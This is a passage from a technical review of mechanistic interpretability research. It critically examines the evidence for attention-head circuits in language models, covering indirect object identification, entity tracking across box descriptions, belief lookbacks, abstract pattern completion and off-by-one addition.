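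So the two groups together carry most of the position signal and very little of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads probably pick up the name at the second "John", where the token is already available. This experiment is also stronger evidence that stages 2 and 3 are connected than the separate path patches are, since changing the same information at either stage has nearly the same effect.

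However, the team patched both groups of heads together, so the result doesn't show how much each head contributes. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* reports that the duplicate-token heads in the first layer contain almost only information about the repeated name, while the one in layer 3 also contains positional information. Head 0.1 may therefore contribute little to the position signal, even though it and head 3.0 are both labeled duplicate-token heads.

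The induction heads' role was unexpected. An induction head normally helps predict a continuation, so after the second "John" it should raise the logit of "went". Here the S-inhibition heads use its output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not investigate how this works. The later finding about "and" suggests a partial explanation. If "John" is the first name in the sentence, the next token is "and", so an induction head that attends there could pick up the information that "John" preceded it.

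Tracing what affects the keys of the S-inhibition heads led to three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which have less distinct attention patterns. For example, the token 5.8 attends to most after the start token is "went", which gets less than 0.1 of its attention. The team called these heads "fuzzy" versions of the duplicate-token and induction heads, hypothesised that they amplify the position signal, and included them in the circuit. The duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 also affected the keys, but in the opposite direction from their effect on the values. A duplicate-token head can therefore help the model through one input of an S-inhibition head and hinder it through another, which ablating the whole head would not reveal.

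### Stage 4: previous-token heads

Wang and colleagues could now test whether heads 5.5 and 6.9 work like the induction heads in the two-layer model. If they do, a previous-token head should write information about "John" into the residual stream at "went".

The team path patched earlier heads into the induction heads' keys at that position and found two main senders, heads 2.2 and 4.11. On the random sequences, these two heads had the highest average attention to the preceding token of any heads in the model. The team had selected them by their effect on the answer, so this was a separate check, and because it used unrelated text, it is stronger evidence than attention on the original prompts would have been.

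At the second "John", Wang and colleagues also tested the query route that Olsson and colleagues had described in GPT-2, and found no significant effect. On these prompts, only the standard key route has clear support.

The fourth stage was narrower than the first, in which the team tested every head for a direct effect on the answer. In the fourth stage, the team used the known mechanism to choose which input and position to test. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the test would have missed heads that affect the induction heads at other positions.

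### The chain from input to output

The table lists the head classes roughly in the order in which the model uses them.

| Class | Heads | Main attention | Main connection found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" to the first "John" | Keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0; fuzzy: 0.10 | Second "John" to the first | Values of the S-inhibition heads (keys for the fuzzy head) |
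| Induction | 5.5, 6.9; fuzzy: 5.8, 5.9 | Second "John" to "went" | Values of the S-inhibition heads (keys for the fuzzy heads) |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" to the second "John" | Queries of the name movers |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" to "Mary" | Output, raising "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" to "Mary" | Output, lowering "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Varies | Output, mainly after ablation of the name movers |

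This makes 26 heads in seven classes, which the team then tested as a whole for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Wang and colleagues give a count of 28 in a workshop abstract of the same work.

The circuit has two routes to the S-inhibition heads, although its diagram looks like a single chain. The duplicate-token heads can find the first "John" by themselves, while the induction heads need the previous-token heads. Both routes supply information about the position of the first "John", so the model can detect the repetition in more than one way.

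### What the search left open

Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads and did not intervene on the MLPs, so a "direct" connection between two heads can include processing by MLPs.

In a separate experiment, the researchers ablated the MLP layers. Removing the first one reversed the model's preference between the names, while removing any other single layer had little effect. But removing all the later layers together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The later MLPs are therefore necessary as a group, although testing them one at a time would have suggested otherwise. The circuit doesn't explain what they contribute.

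The team also listed checks they had skipped for lack of time. For the duplicate-token heads, they wanted to check whether the query and key matrices match identical tokens, and whether the value and output matrices copy positional information. For the induction heads, they wanted to use the weights to trace copying and the connection to the previous-token heads, as Elhage and colleagues did for the two-layer model. They also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

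Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, provide some of the missing evidence from the weights. Their method breaks each weight matrix into many small components, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. They rank possible connections by how well the direction one component writes matches the direction another reads, and by how strongly the two are active together on real text.

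They found a component in duplicate-token head 3.0 that responds to repeated names and tokens, and another in induction head 5.5 that is related to induction. Both were among the strongest contributors to two components in the value matrix of S-inhibition head 8.6, which agrees with the connections from stage 3. The same two components also feed a component in 8.6's key matrix. Removing that key component and a matching one in the query matrix substantially reduced the head's attention to the second "John". This result begins to explain the attention pattern that the 2022 team had left unexplained. The outputs of 8.6 feed the queries of the name movers and the negative name movers.

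This evidence is also limited. Cao and colleagues tested the attention patterns within heads by removing components directly, but they relied mainly on the ranking scores for the connections between heads. Some components were less specific than the task would suggest. One component in head 5.5 responds to tokens that follow any name, not just the token after "John", and several similar components remain only partly understood.

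*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) traced the circuit without corrupted prompts. Franco and Crovella split the matrix that compares a head's queries and keys into 64 parts. For a given pair of tokens, 20 or fewer of these parts usually account for the head's attention score, and often just two or three do. They measured how much each earlier head writes into the directions that those parts read. The earlier heads they identified this way generally included ones already known to work with the later head.

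The agreement makes it less likely that the known connections are artefacts of the three-name prompts. But Franco and Crovella used the same 15 templates, so their results can't show whether the same heads do this work in sentences built differently. Their method also explains only where a head attends, so it can support the query and key connections in stages 2 and 4, but not the value connections through which the S-inhibition heads receive the position of the first "John".

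## Which chains track what each box contains?

GPT-2 small relies mainly on position to choose between two names. Larger models also use position in entity tracking, a task with more items to distinguish. A typical prompt is "The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1, the clock is in Box 2 … Box 1 contains the", and the correct next word is "peach".

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) searched for the heads that track what each box contains in Llama-7B, a 2023 Meta model with 1,024 heads. Their prompts described seven boxes and always named the object before the box. If a description had read "Box 1 contains the peach", the end of the prompt would have repeated its wording, and an induction head could have supplied the answer.

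### Four groups of heads

The team ran path patching backward from the output on 300 prompts and scored each connection by how much it lowered the probability of the right word. They found four groups:

| Group | Where it acts | What it reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, value fetcher | Last word, "the" | The correct object | The object, to the output |
| B, position transmitter | Last word, "the" | The box label in the question | The object's position, to group A's queries |
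| C, position detector | The box label in the question | The same label in the description | The object's position, to group B's values |
| D, structure reader | The box label in the description | The phrase around that label | Information about the phrase, to group C's values |

In the example, group D acts at the "1" in "the peach is in Box 1" and collects information about that phrase. Group C acts at the "1" near the end, attends to the earlier "1" and copies what group D wrote there. Group B brings this information to the last word, where it enters group A's queries. Group A then attends to "peach" in the description and copies it directly to the end of the prompt, so the other three groups only help to locate the word.

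The team kept 50, 10, 25 and 5 heads in groups A to D. They then dropped heads that added less than 1% to the circuit's accuracy when related heads were also missing, which left 40, 7, 20 and 5. The team counted a head separately at each position, so some heads appear more than once in these 72 entries. Head 11.23, for example, is in groups B, C and D. Each label therefore describes only what a head does at one position in the prompt.

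To learn what information the groups of heads pass on, the team patched their outputs from one prompt into another. They chose the prompts so that each kind of information should lead to a different answer. Suppose the original prompt is about the first of three boxes, which contain a document, a pot and a cross. The other prompt has different boxes and objects, and is about its third box, which contains a computer. If the patched heads carry the object, the model should answer "computer". If they carry the position, it should answer "cross", the third object in the original prompt. The team used another pair of prompts to test for the box label.

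A trained filter then selected the heads that changed the answer in each way. It picked all 40 heads in group A for the object, and 5 of the 7 in group B and 14 of the 20 in group C for the position. Group D fitted none of the three, so its label, "structure reader", is based on its attention pattern, which stays mostly within its own phrase. This is the least supported of the four labels. Removing group D also reduced accuracy the least, from 66% for the full model to 58%.

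With every head outside the circuit mean-ablated, the model answered 66% of prompts correctly. Random circuits with the same number of heads at each position scored 0%. They are a weak baseline, because guessing among the seven objects would give 14%. The random circuits probably damaged the model so badly that it no longer named objects from the prompt. The circuit also leaves out heads that can do the same work as group A, since removing group A reduced the circuit's accuracy to 0% but left the full model's at 19%.

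### The same circuit after fine-tuning

Prakash and colleagues mainly studied what fine-tuning changes. Two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82% on the box task. The original circuit alone reached 73% and 72% in these models, so the same heads still account for most of the ability.

A new search in one of them, Goat-7B, found a circuit of 175 heads, including 54 of the original 72. The team concluded that fine-tuning adds components to the circuit. But this search began with 200 heads instead of 90, which explains part of the difference in size. The larger circuit also scored 77% in the original Llama-7B, more than the full model's 66%, which suggests that many of the extra heads were already useful before fine-tuning.

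The team also inserted outputs from Goat-7B's value fetchers into Llama-7B, which raised Llama-7B's accuracy to about that of Goat-7B. They took this as a sign that fine-tuning improves the value fetchers. However, the value fetchers are the last group in the chain, so their outputs also reflect any improvement in earlier groups.

In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) repeated the search in a newer Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had also been trained on arithmetic. The circuit they found scored 81% by itself, compared with 85% for the full model.

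### Lookbacks and binding identifiers

The patching tests showed that groups B and C carry a position, but didn't show what kind. Feng and Steinhardt had proposed in 2023 that a model attaches the same *binding ID* to two things that belong together, a vector that doesn't depend on what they are. Later work described *ordering IDs*, which mark whether something came first, second and so on.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses ordering IDs to explain how models answer questions about short stories. In a simplified version of one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

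They propose that the model answers through *lookbacks*. Attention heads copy one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the *address*, sits beside the *payload*, the information that a head will later retrieve. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to a later token. At that token, a head forms its query from the pointer, matches it with the key formed from the address, and retrieves the payload. An induction pair makes only one such copy, placing a token's identity at the next token.

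The story requires two lookbacks. In the *binding lookback*, the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup lead to "second", the ordering ID of the matching drink. In the *answer lookback*, "second" leads to the word "coffee".

The team tested this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct with another story that reversed the order of the characters and objects and used new drinks. Its answer was the first drink, tea. They patched the vector at the last token from this story into the run on the original one:

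- After layer 56, the answer changed to "tea", so the vector already contained the word.
- Between layers 34 and 52, it changed to "beer", the first drink in the original story.

"Beer" is the wrong answer to both questions. Copying the pointer "first" would produce it, but copying a word from the other story couldn't. A drop in accuracy would be much weaker evidence because many kinds of damage can cause one.

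A third lookback seems to handle stories that say whether one character can see the other. Between layers 24 and 31, patching the visibility sentence together with the question and answer tokens changed the answer, but patching either part alone had no effect. This fits a lookback, because changing only one side would leave a pointer without a matching address.

Each experiment used 80 stories that the model already answered correctly. The team patched residual stream vectors, or parts of them, rather than individual heads, so the results show which information is present at each layer and position but not which heads move it. The value fetchers in Llama-7B use a position to find an object, as the heads in an answer lookback would need to, but the 2025 experiments were on other models.

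### When a box receives another object

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, added instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". (Their first author is not the Tang who led the puzzle study described earlier.)

The researchers first used linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a model's internal vectors, to test whether the model keeps a running list of what every box contains. In CodeLlama-13B, a Llama model for code, probes at the last word identified whether an object was in the queried box with nearly 90% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 30%, where chance is about 12%. The model seems to collect information about one box when the question comes, without first building a list of every box's contents.

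The team then compared the circuits for described and newly added objects. If Box 1 contains a peach and then receives a watch, "peach" and "watch" are both correct continuations. They ran the four-stage search twice on such prompts, scoring heads once by the probability of the described object and once by the probability of the added one. The two circuits share a fair number of heads in groups A and B, but very few in groups C and D.

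Different heads can still do the same job. To test this, Tang and colleagues took one circuit, replaced one group with its counterpart from the other circuit, and mean-ablated all the remaining heads. They measured how often the circuit's object was still one of the model's two most likely next words. In CodeLlama-13B, group D did best, although its two versions share few heads and attend to different phrases. They conclude that both versions bind an object to its box. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, every group except C could replace its counterpart.

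The conclusion about group D needs another comparison, with the group left empty or filled with random heads, to show how much the substitutes contribute. In Llama-7B, removing group D lowered the circuit's accuracy from 66% to 46%, so a circuit can do fairly well without the group.

The signal from group B to group A gives better evidence of a shared mechanism. The team searched the residual stream for directions that carry the described object's position. Patching only those directions also redirected the model's answer for the added object, and directions found for the added object worked equally well for the described one. Different early heads therefore seem to supply positions in the same format.

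These circuits account only for the first word of an answer. CodeLlama-13B got that word right on 91% of the prompts but listed the full contents on only 19%. When it failed to list them all, it usually left out either the described or the added objects.

### A removal tag that ignores the box

Removal is harder to trace because a correct answer leaves out the removed object. Tang and colleagues compared prompts with and without a removal instruction and found that the removed object ranked lower among likely next words with the instruction. Its rank also fell, though less, when the instruction removed it from a box that the question didn't mention, which suggested that the model suppresses the object everywhere.

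The team trained probes to tell whether a box contained an object, had lost it or had never had it. The probes worked at both the object and the box label in the removal instruction. When the team erased the signal at the object in an early layer, the model included the removed object in its answer again. Erasing it at the box label didn't have this effect, even though the probes were more accurate there. The model therefore seems to rely on a suppression tag on the object, regardless of which box lost it.

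In the original dataset, each object occurs only once, so this shortcut gives the right answer. The team predicted three situations in which it would fail, and tested each with 300 prompts. The table gives the share of prompts in which the model wrongly left out the object:

| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 contains … | 84% | 49% |
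| Same object in two boxes | Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. Box 3 contains … | 56% | 27% |
| Object put back | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. Box 0 contains … | 62% | 1% |

The clearest test is the case where two boxes contain the same object. Removing an object from the wrong box is ambiguous because a reader might assume that the instruction gives the wrong box number. The third prediction held for CodeLlama-13B but not for Llama-3.1-70B, which almost always listed an object that had been put back.

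CodeLlama-13B often omits objects anyway, so the failures alone don't prove that the tag is responsible. To test this, the team erased the tag in the failed cases. At the best layer, this restored the object in 66% of CodeLlama-13B's failures with the wrong box and 73% of those with two copies. It restored the object in only 24% of failures where the object had come back, perhaps because the model must also determine which instruction came last.

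The team didn't find a chain of heads that carries out the removal. They tested whether the removal instruction passes on a position, as groups B and C do, but patching it produced the predicted answer in only about 15% of cases.

### Swapping the contents of two boxes

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) studied a different kind of change, in which two boxes swap contents. For example, a prompt says that Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, then says to swap the items in R and S. Asked what Box R contains, the model should answer "sock".

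Oh and Demberg argue that a model leaves the original pairs in place when it reads the swap instruction, rather than updating both boxes. When the question comes, it replaces R's binding ID with S's and fetches the object that has that ID. Patching in Gemma-2-9B supports this account. Information about the sock went directly from the original description to the answer. Patching the end of the swap instruction affected only the answer about the box in question, while patching the colon before the answer had a stronger effect for all three boxes.

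They searched for the heads in five greedy stages, starting from the answer. At each stage, they scored every head as a possible sender on 100 prompts and kept a fixed number with the most negative average effect:

| Group | Label | Proposed role | Heads kept at first | Heads left in Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answer retriever | Copies the object | 50 | 11 |
| B | Dereferencer | Uses the updated binding to locate the object | 50 | 17 |
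| C | Position updater | Attends to the box that now matters | 25 | 9 |
| D | Swap position transmitter | Passes on which boxes the instruction swaps | 10 | 1 |
| E | Binding anchor | Supplies the original binding | 10 | 0 |

The search had no rule for stopping early, so it would return five groups whether or not the model used five. Pruning then left 38 of the model's 672 heads and removed all of group E. Oh and Demberg suggest that other heads may carry the binding, or that it may already be in the residual stream. Either could be true, but the label "binding anchor" applies to no head in this model.

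On 300 new prompts, the 38 heads had an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of the same size. An answer counted as correct if the right object had the highest logit among the three candidates, so the random sets did about as well as guessing. The circuit favoured the right object less strongly than its accuracy suggests, by an average margin of 2.76, compared with 8.87 for the full model.

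### Testing the pointer

If group B locates the object, its attention pattern should act as a pointer. Oh and Demberg tested this by taking the group's attention weights at the colon from a prompt whose answer was the first object and inserting them into the original run, where the answer was the second. This raised the logit of "rabbit", the first object in the original prompt, by 6.79, compared with 2.17 when they did the same with group A. Group B's attention can therefore redirect the model to another object.

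As a control, Oh and Demberg inserted attention weights from a prompt with the same structure but different objects. The answer to that prompt was "egg", and its logit in the original run rose by only 0.26. They conclude that group B passes on an address rather than an object. But the control was very unlikely to fail, because the original prompt contains no "egg" for the heads to copy. Measuring whether "sock" kept its lead would have been a harder test.

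They next tested whether group B finds the object by matching binding IDs. They averaged the group's queries over prompts that required one ID and over prompts that required another, then used the difference to shift the query from the first ID to the second. They shifted the keys similarly. If both the query and the keys carry the ID, changing only one of them should redirect attention to another box and its object, while changing them together should leave attention where it was.

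The table's last column gives the change in the logarithm of the ratio between attention to the new pair and attention to the original one. A value of 2.66 means this ratio became about 14 times as large.

| Model | Accuracy: full / circuit / random | Heads kept | Left in group E | Shift in attention: query / keys / both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 / 0.89 / 0.34 | 38 of 672 | 0 | 2.66 / 2.08 / −0.12 |
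| Gemma-3-12B | 1.00 / 0.91 / 0.38 | 83 of 768 | 8 | 0.26 / 0.29 / −0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 / 0.71 / 0.34 | 42 of 672 | 0 | −0.46 / 1.32 / 1.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 / 0.84 / 0.38 | 40 of 1,024 | 1 | 0.18 / 1.20 / 0.98 |

Gemma-2-9B behaves as the matching account predicts. In the two Llama models, changing the keys has a clear effect, but changing the query does little and doesn't cancel that effect. Oh and Demberg conclude that Gemma models match queries with keys, while Llama models carry the binding mainly in the keys.

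The evidence for the Llama models is fairly consistent. The smaller one gave almost the same results on just the prompts it answered correctly, so its lower accuracy probably doesn't explain the pattern. The evidence for a Gemma pattern comes mostly from one model. In Gemma-3-12B, changing the query switched the most-attended pair in 4% of prompts, while a random change did so in 8%.

### What could have contradicted the roles

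Both 2026 studies took their role schemes from the 2024 paper. Tang and colleagues looked for the same four groups and relied on the earlier descriptions of what each group does. Their swap tests could have produced evidence against the scheme, and the group C test in Gemma-2-2B did. The direction tests could also have shown that the positions of described and added objects use different directions, but these tests covered only what groups A and B use at the last word. The descriptions of groups C and D still depend mainly on the 2024 study, which had no direct evidence for what group D passes on.

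Oh and Demberg call the earlier roles an "interpretive scaffold" but selected their heads independently, so the scheme could have failed. Their circuit could have done no better than random heads, a group could have been empty, or group B could have failed the pointer test. Group E was empty in two of the four models, and group B was not the main pointer in Llama-3.2-3B. Oh and Demberg treat group E as optional and the other differences as variations between models. That may be right, but if an empty group counts as a variant of the scheme, the experiment doesn't test how many stages the chain has.

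Other researchers have begun to treat the roles as settled. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes the 2024 groups in a reference answer used to test AI systems that try to explain how models work. According to this answer, structure readers gather information about each box separately and give position detectors context. An AI system that reported the structure readers' function as unknown would be closer to what the 2024 experiments established but wouldn't match the reference answer.

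## Which chains apply a rule shown in the prompt?

In the box tasks, the prompt states the facts the model needs. In other tasks, the prompt only gives examples of a rule, which the model has to work out and apply to something new. Researchers have looked for chains of heads in two such tasks, one using abstract patterns of arbitrary tokens and the other using sums whose answers are all one too high.

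### From tokens to roles and back

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested language models on patterns like "pen sky pen, map oak map, tin fog", where the right continuation is "tin". This prompt follows the pattern ABA, while others follow ABB. The words here are invented for illustration. The real prompts use random tokens, so the model can't rely on associations between particular words. Llama-3.1-70B completed 95% of the patterns correctly after two examples.

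The team proposes that the model does this in three stages:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, act at the last item of each example. At the second "pen", such a head attends to the first "pen" and copies where that word stands in the example, but not the word itself. This marks the item as an A.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last item of each example, collect the marks there and predict that the next item is also an A.
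3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, also act at the end of the prompt. They find the token that has the role A in the unfinished example and copy it, which gives "tin".

The third stage works only if the model has already linked the role A to "tin". Yang and colleagues assume it does this with something like Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs.

### A pair of prompts for each stage

The team used activation patching to find the heads, with two kinds of altered prompt:

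| Prompt | Text | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | pen sky pen, map oak map, tin fog | tin |
| Roles changed | sky pen pen, oak map map, fog tin | tin |
| Last tokens swapped | pen sky pen, map oak map, fog tin | fog |

In the second prompt, the examples end with the same words as in the original, but those words now have the role B. If a head carries the role, patching its output into the original run should make the model predict the B of the original prompt, "fog". Since "fog" is the wrong answer to both prompts, patching a head that carried only the answer couldn't produce it. Patching at the last item of each example identified the symbol abstraction heads, and patching at the end of the prompt identified the symbolic induction heads.

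For the retrieval heads, the team took activations from the third version of the prompt, which keeps the rule but swaps the last two tokens, and patched them in at the end of the prompt. Patching a head that carries the word itself should change the answer to "fog".

The score is the change in the logit of "fog" minus the logit of "tin". Yang and colleagues used a permutation test to keep only scores significantly above zero, allowing for the large number of heads. The plotted scores for single heads reach about 0.5, 1.0 and 1.2 in the three stages. A positive score can mean that the model switched its answer or only that it became less sure of the original one.

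The team scored every head for each stage separately, so this wasn't a conditional search. The evidence for a chain is that the effects appear in the predicted order of layers and at the predicted positions, and that the highest-scoring heads mostly attend where predicted. Path patching from the symbol abstraction heads into the inputs of the symbolic induction heads would test the chain more directly.

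In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues also ablated the heads in order of their scores. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for all three sets. As a control, they ablated the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, and had to remove almost every head in the model to get the same drop. This is good evidence that the model depends on the selected heads, but low-scoring heads are a weaker control than random ones.

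The published version covers 13 models from four families. The results were similar in Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, but less clear in GPT-2. Yang and colleagues add in their conference slides that the GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and rarely had symbol abstraction heads.

### Are the roles symbols?

Yang and colleagues call these representations symbols because a role has the same representation whichever token fills it, and because the representation works as a pointer to a token stored elsewhere.

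The patching experiments don't establish the first property, because the prompts with different roles contain the same tokens. A head could write something specific to "pen" and still pass the test. The evidence for token-independence comes from comparing the heads' outputs across prompts. For the first two sets of heads, outputs were similar mainly when the roles matched, but also somewhat similar when the tokens matched. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the variables aren't perfectly abstract and conclude that the model probably performs an approximate version of the three stages.

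The second property has better support, since patching a role changes which token the model retrieves. But "symbol" is only one possible description of what the heads carry. In this task, A is always the first item of an example and B the second, so a head that writes "A" could equally be writing "first item" or "the rule is ABA", and the experiments can't distinguish these possibilities. The team itself describes symbol abstraction heads as copying a position, so the mechanism may be close to the position pointers in the box tasks.

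The "rule" reading also fits another of their results. A head's score as a symbolic induction head correlated at only 0.13 with the usual score for induction heads, but at 0.82 with the score for function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task.

The paper argues that a pointer that works for arbitrary tokens is a basic part of symbol processing, whatever form it takes. It also reports similar stages in letter-string and verbal analogies, where the relations are more varied than "same token". That makes a mechanism specific to ABA patterns less likely. However, the paper notes that different tasks may use different heads, so the shared part may be the procedure rather than one circuit.

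### Which stages reappear in small models?

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers from scratch on a shorter version of the task, with one example before the unfinished pattern. Their standard model was the same size as GPT-2 small.

Symbol abstraction heads reappeared in the first layer, where three heads attended from the last item of the example to the matching earlier token and had outputs that depended mainly on the rule rather than the tokens. Symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads did not reappear. Li and Webb propose that the model instead stores the two tokens of the unfinished pattern in separate parts of the residual stream at the last position. In their account, later layers then rotate these parts according to the rule, so that the right token ends up where the model reads its output.

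Their evidence for the rotation is mostly descriptive. They trained probes to tell whether the first token of the unfinished pattern was the right answer under one rule, then tested them on the other rule. In the first five layers, the probes tracked the token's role perfectly. From the eighth layer on, they tracked the right answer perfectly. This shows that the information changes form between these two stages, but not that a rotation causes the change.

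The evidence for token-independent roles is stronger than in the 2025 study. Li and Webb averaged the residual stream at the last item of the example, separately over many ABA prompts and many ABB prompts. They added the difference between the averages to prompts with new tokens and measured the flip rate, which is how often the model switched to the answer that the other rule would give. A high flip rate means that the same change works for many different tokens, which the earlier patching experiments didn't test. It doesn't show whether the added vector represents a role or a rule, and Li and Webb describe the vector in both ways.

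They found that more varied training data led to higher flip rates:

| Factor | Less varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Tokens that always had the same role | 100% | Near 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

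With 200 training examples, the model couldn't solve new prompts, so a low flip rate is unsurprising. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, it solved them but had a flip rate of only 5%, which suggests that it used another method. The effect of the number of rules is harder to interpret because the ten rules had five items each, while the two rules had three.

Li and Webb took these measurements when the models first reached 95% accuracy. With the small vocabularies, the flip rate rose sharply after much longer training, so varied data may partly determine how soon the mechanism appears rather than whether it does.

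The architecture mattered less. Flip rates stayed at 90% or above in models that had separate MLP weights for each position, used the same matrix for queries, keys and values, or replaced the dot product in attention with a small network. Even a plain MLP without attention reached 100%. A high flip rate is therefore evidence of information that doesn't depend on particular tokens, but not of a chain of attention heads.

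*Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) also reports that a two-layer model can learn an abstract template and complete it correctly. Li and Webb suggest that the two missing stages may need more varied rules, or more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they haven't tested this.

### Sums that are one too high

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where the expected answer is 7. All six models they tested learned from examples to add the extra one, and improved with more examples.

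Unlike Yang and colleagues, they ran a conditional search, working backward through Gemma-2-9B by path patching from prompts with ordinary sums into prompts with off-by-one sums. The score was the change in the logit difference between 6 and 7, divided by the gap in that difference between the two kinds of prompt. A score of −100% means the model has gone back to ordinary addition.

1. They first patched into the output and found ten heads with effects above 2%. Four of these, in the last two layers, attend mainly to the current token and the start of the prompt. The team called them *consolidation heads*. The other six attend from the last "=" to the answers in the examples, and the team called them *function induction heads*.
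2. They then patched into the values of the function induction heads and found eight *previous-token heads*. At the answer in each example, these attend to the "=" just before it.
3. Further patching found no new heads with large effects, so they stopped.

They propose that the model first predicts the ordinary answer, such as 2, at the "=" in each example. When the next token is 3 instead, the previous-token heads record the discrepancy at that token. The function induction heads carry it to the last "=" as a signal to add one, and the consolidation heads weigh this signal against the ordinary answer.

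The name "function induction" comes from the resemblance to the ordinary induction pair, which is connected through the later head's keys, but here the search found a connection through the values. The chain is also incomplete for function induction head 25.13, which acts before all eight previous-token heads and so can't receive information from any of them.

The search used four-example prompts, on which the model got only 33% right. Ye and colleagues used 16 examples in most later tests, which raised accuracy to 86%. Searching with four examples can still find heads that move the model towards 7, but it may miss some that matter only when the model follows the rule more reliably.

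### What the function induction heads write

The team replaced the outputs of the six function induction heads with their outputs on ordinary sums. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Doing the same with six random heads had little effect. Zero and mean ablation gave the same result, so the finding doesn't depend on the ablation method.

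This shows that the model needs the heads to add the extra one, but it doesn't show what the heads write. To find out, Ye and colleagues added the heads' outputs to simple prompts such as "2=2, 3=", which normally lead to the answer 3. They measured how this changed the logits of all ten digits for each input.

Head 39.7 raised the logit of the next digit up, and head 32.1 raised the logits of all digits above the input. The test also included three weaker heads, one of which lowered the logit of the input itself. Added together, the nine heads' outputs favoured the next digit up for most inputs. This is the best evidence for calling what the heads do a "function", because their combined effect changes with the input as adding one requires.

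The other labels have less support. On the simple prompts, the consolidation heads together favoured the original digit, which opposed the effect of the function induction heads. Ye and colleagues say they have only a limited understanding of these heads. The previous-token heads raised the logit of the next digit up, as expected, but also raised the logit of the next digit down. The team suggests that averaging the outputs over several tokens may have lost information.

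The whole circuit recovered 78.4% of the gap between ordinary and off-by-one addition, but it still gave the ordinary answer a slightly higher logit, by 0.56 on average. Adding six more heads raised the recovery to 89%, which would be just enough to give the off-by-one answer the higher average logit.

A repeat of the search in three other models found the same groups:

| Model | Consolidation | Function induction | Previous-token |
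|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 (weak) | 7 | 3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3 | 6 | 7 |

In Llama-2-7B, one head is in two groups, and the combined effect of the function induction heads was closer to adding two than adding one. The model was also only 6% accurate on the task. None of its function induction heads were among the function-vector heads that earlier researchers had found in it.

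### The same heads on other tasks

To test whether Gemma-2-9B uses the function induction heads more widely, Ye and colleagues ablated the same six heads on four other tasks: addition with every answer two too high, multiple-choice questions with every answer shifted by one letter, a cipher that shifts letters by two, and addition in base 8. Accuracy fell substantially on all four, and the model largely went back to the ordinary answers. It still answered 12% of the shifted questions and 36% of the cipher problems correctly, but both figures fell to about zero when the team also ablated the three weaker heads.

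These tests show that the heads do more than add one to digits. But all four tasks involve some kind of shift, and Ye and colleagues don't claim that the same heads would induce arbitrary functions.

Base-8 addition shows that a model can use the same heads without having learned the intended rule. The sum 25+16 is 41 in ordinary notation and 43 in base 8, so adding two to the ordinary answer gives the right one. But 60+16 is 76 in both, and 13+35 goes from 48 to 50, which changes both digits. The model changed both digits in only 16% of the sums that required it. When only the last digit needed to change, it left the ordinary answer unchanged in 83% of cases. It also changed the answer in 7% of sums that needed no change. The team concludes that the model has partly learned to add two, but not when to do so.

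Correct answers can be similarly misleading. Ye and colleagues trained a small transformer on an equal mix of ordinary sums and sums that were two too high. It then answered 75.7% of off-by-one prompts correctly, apparently because it averaged the two training rules instead of inferring the new one from the examples.

### How several examples combine

In both chains, some heads collect information within each example, and later heads bring it to the end of the prompt. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested whether these two steps are enough for Gemma-2-2B to do five simpler tasks, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense.

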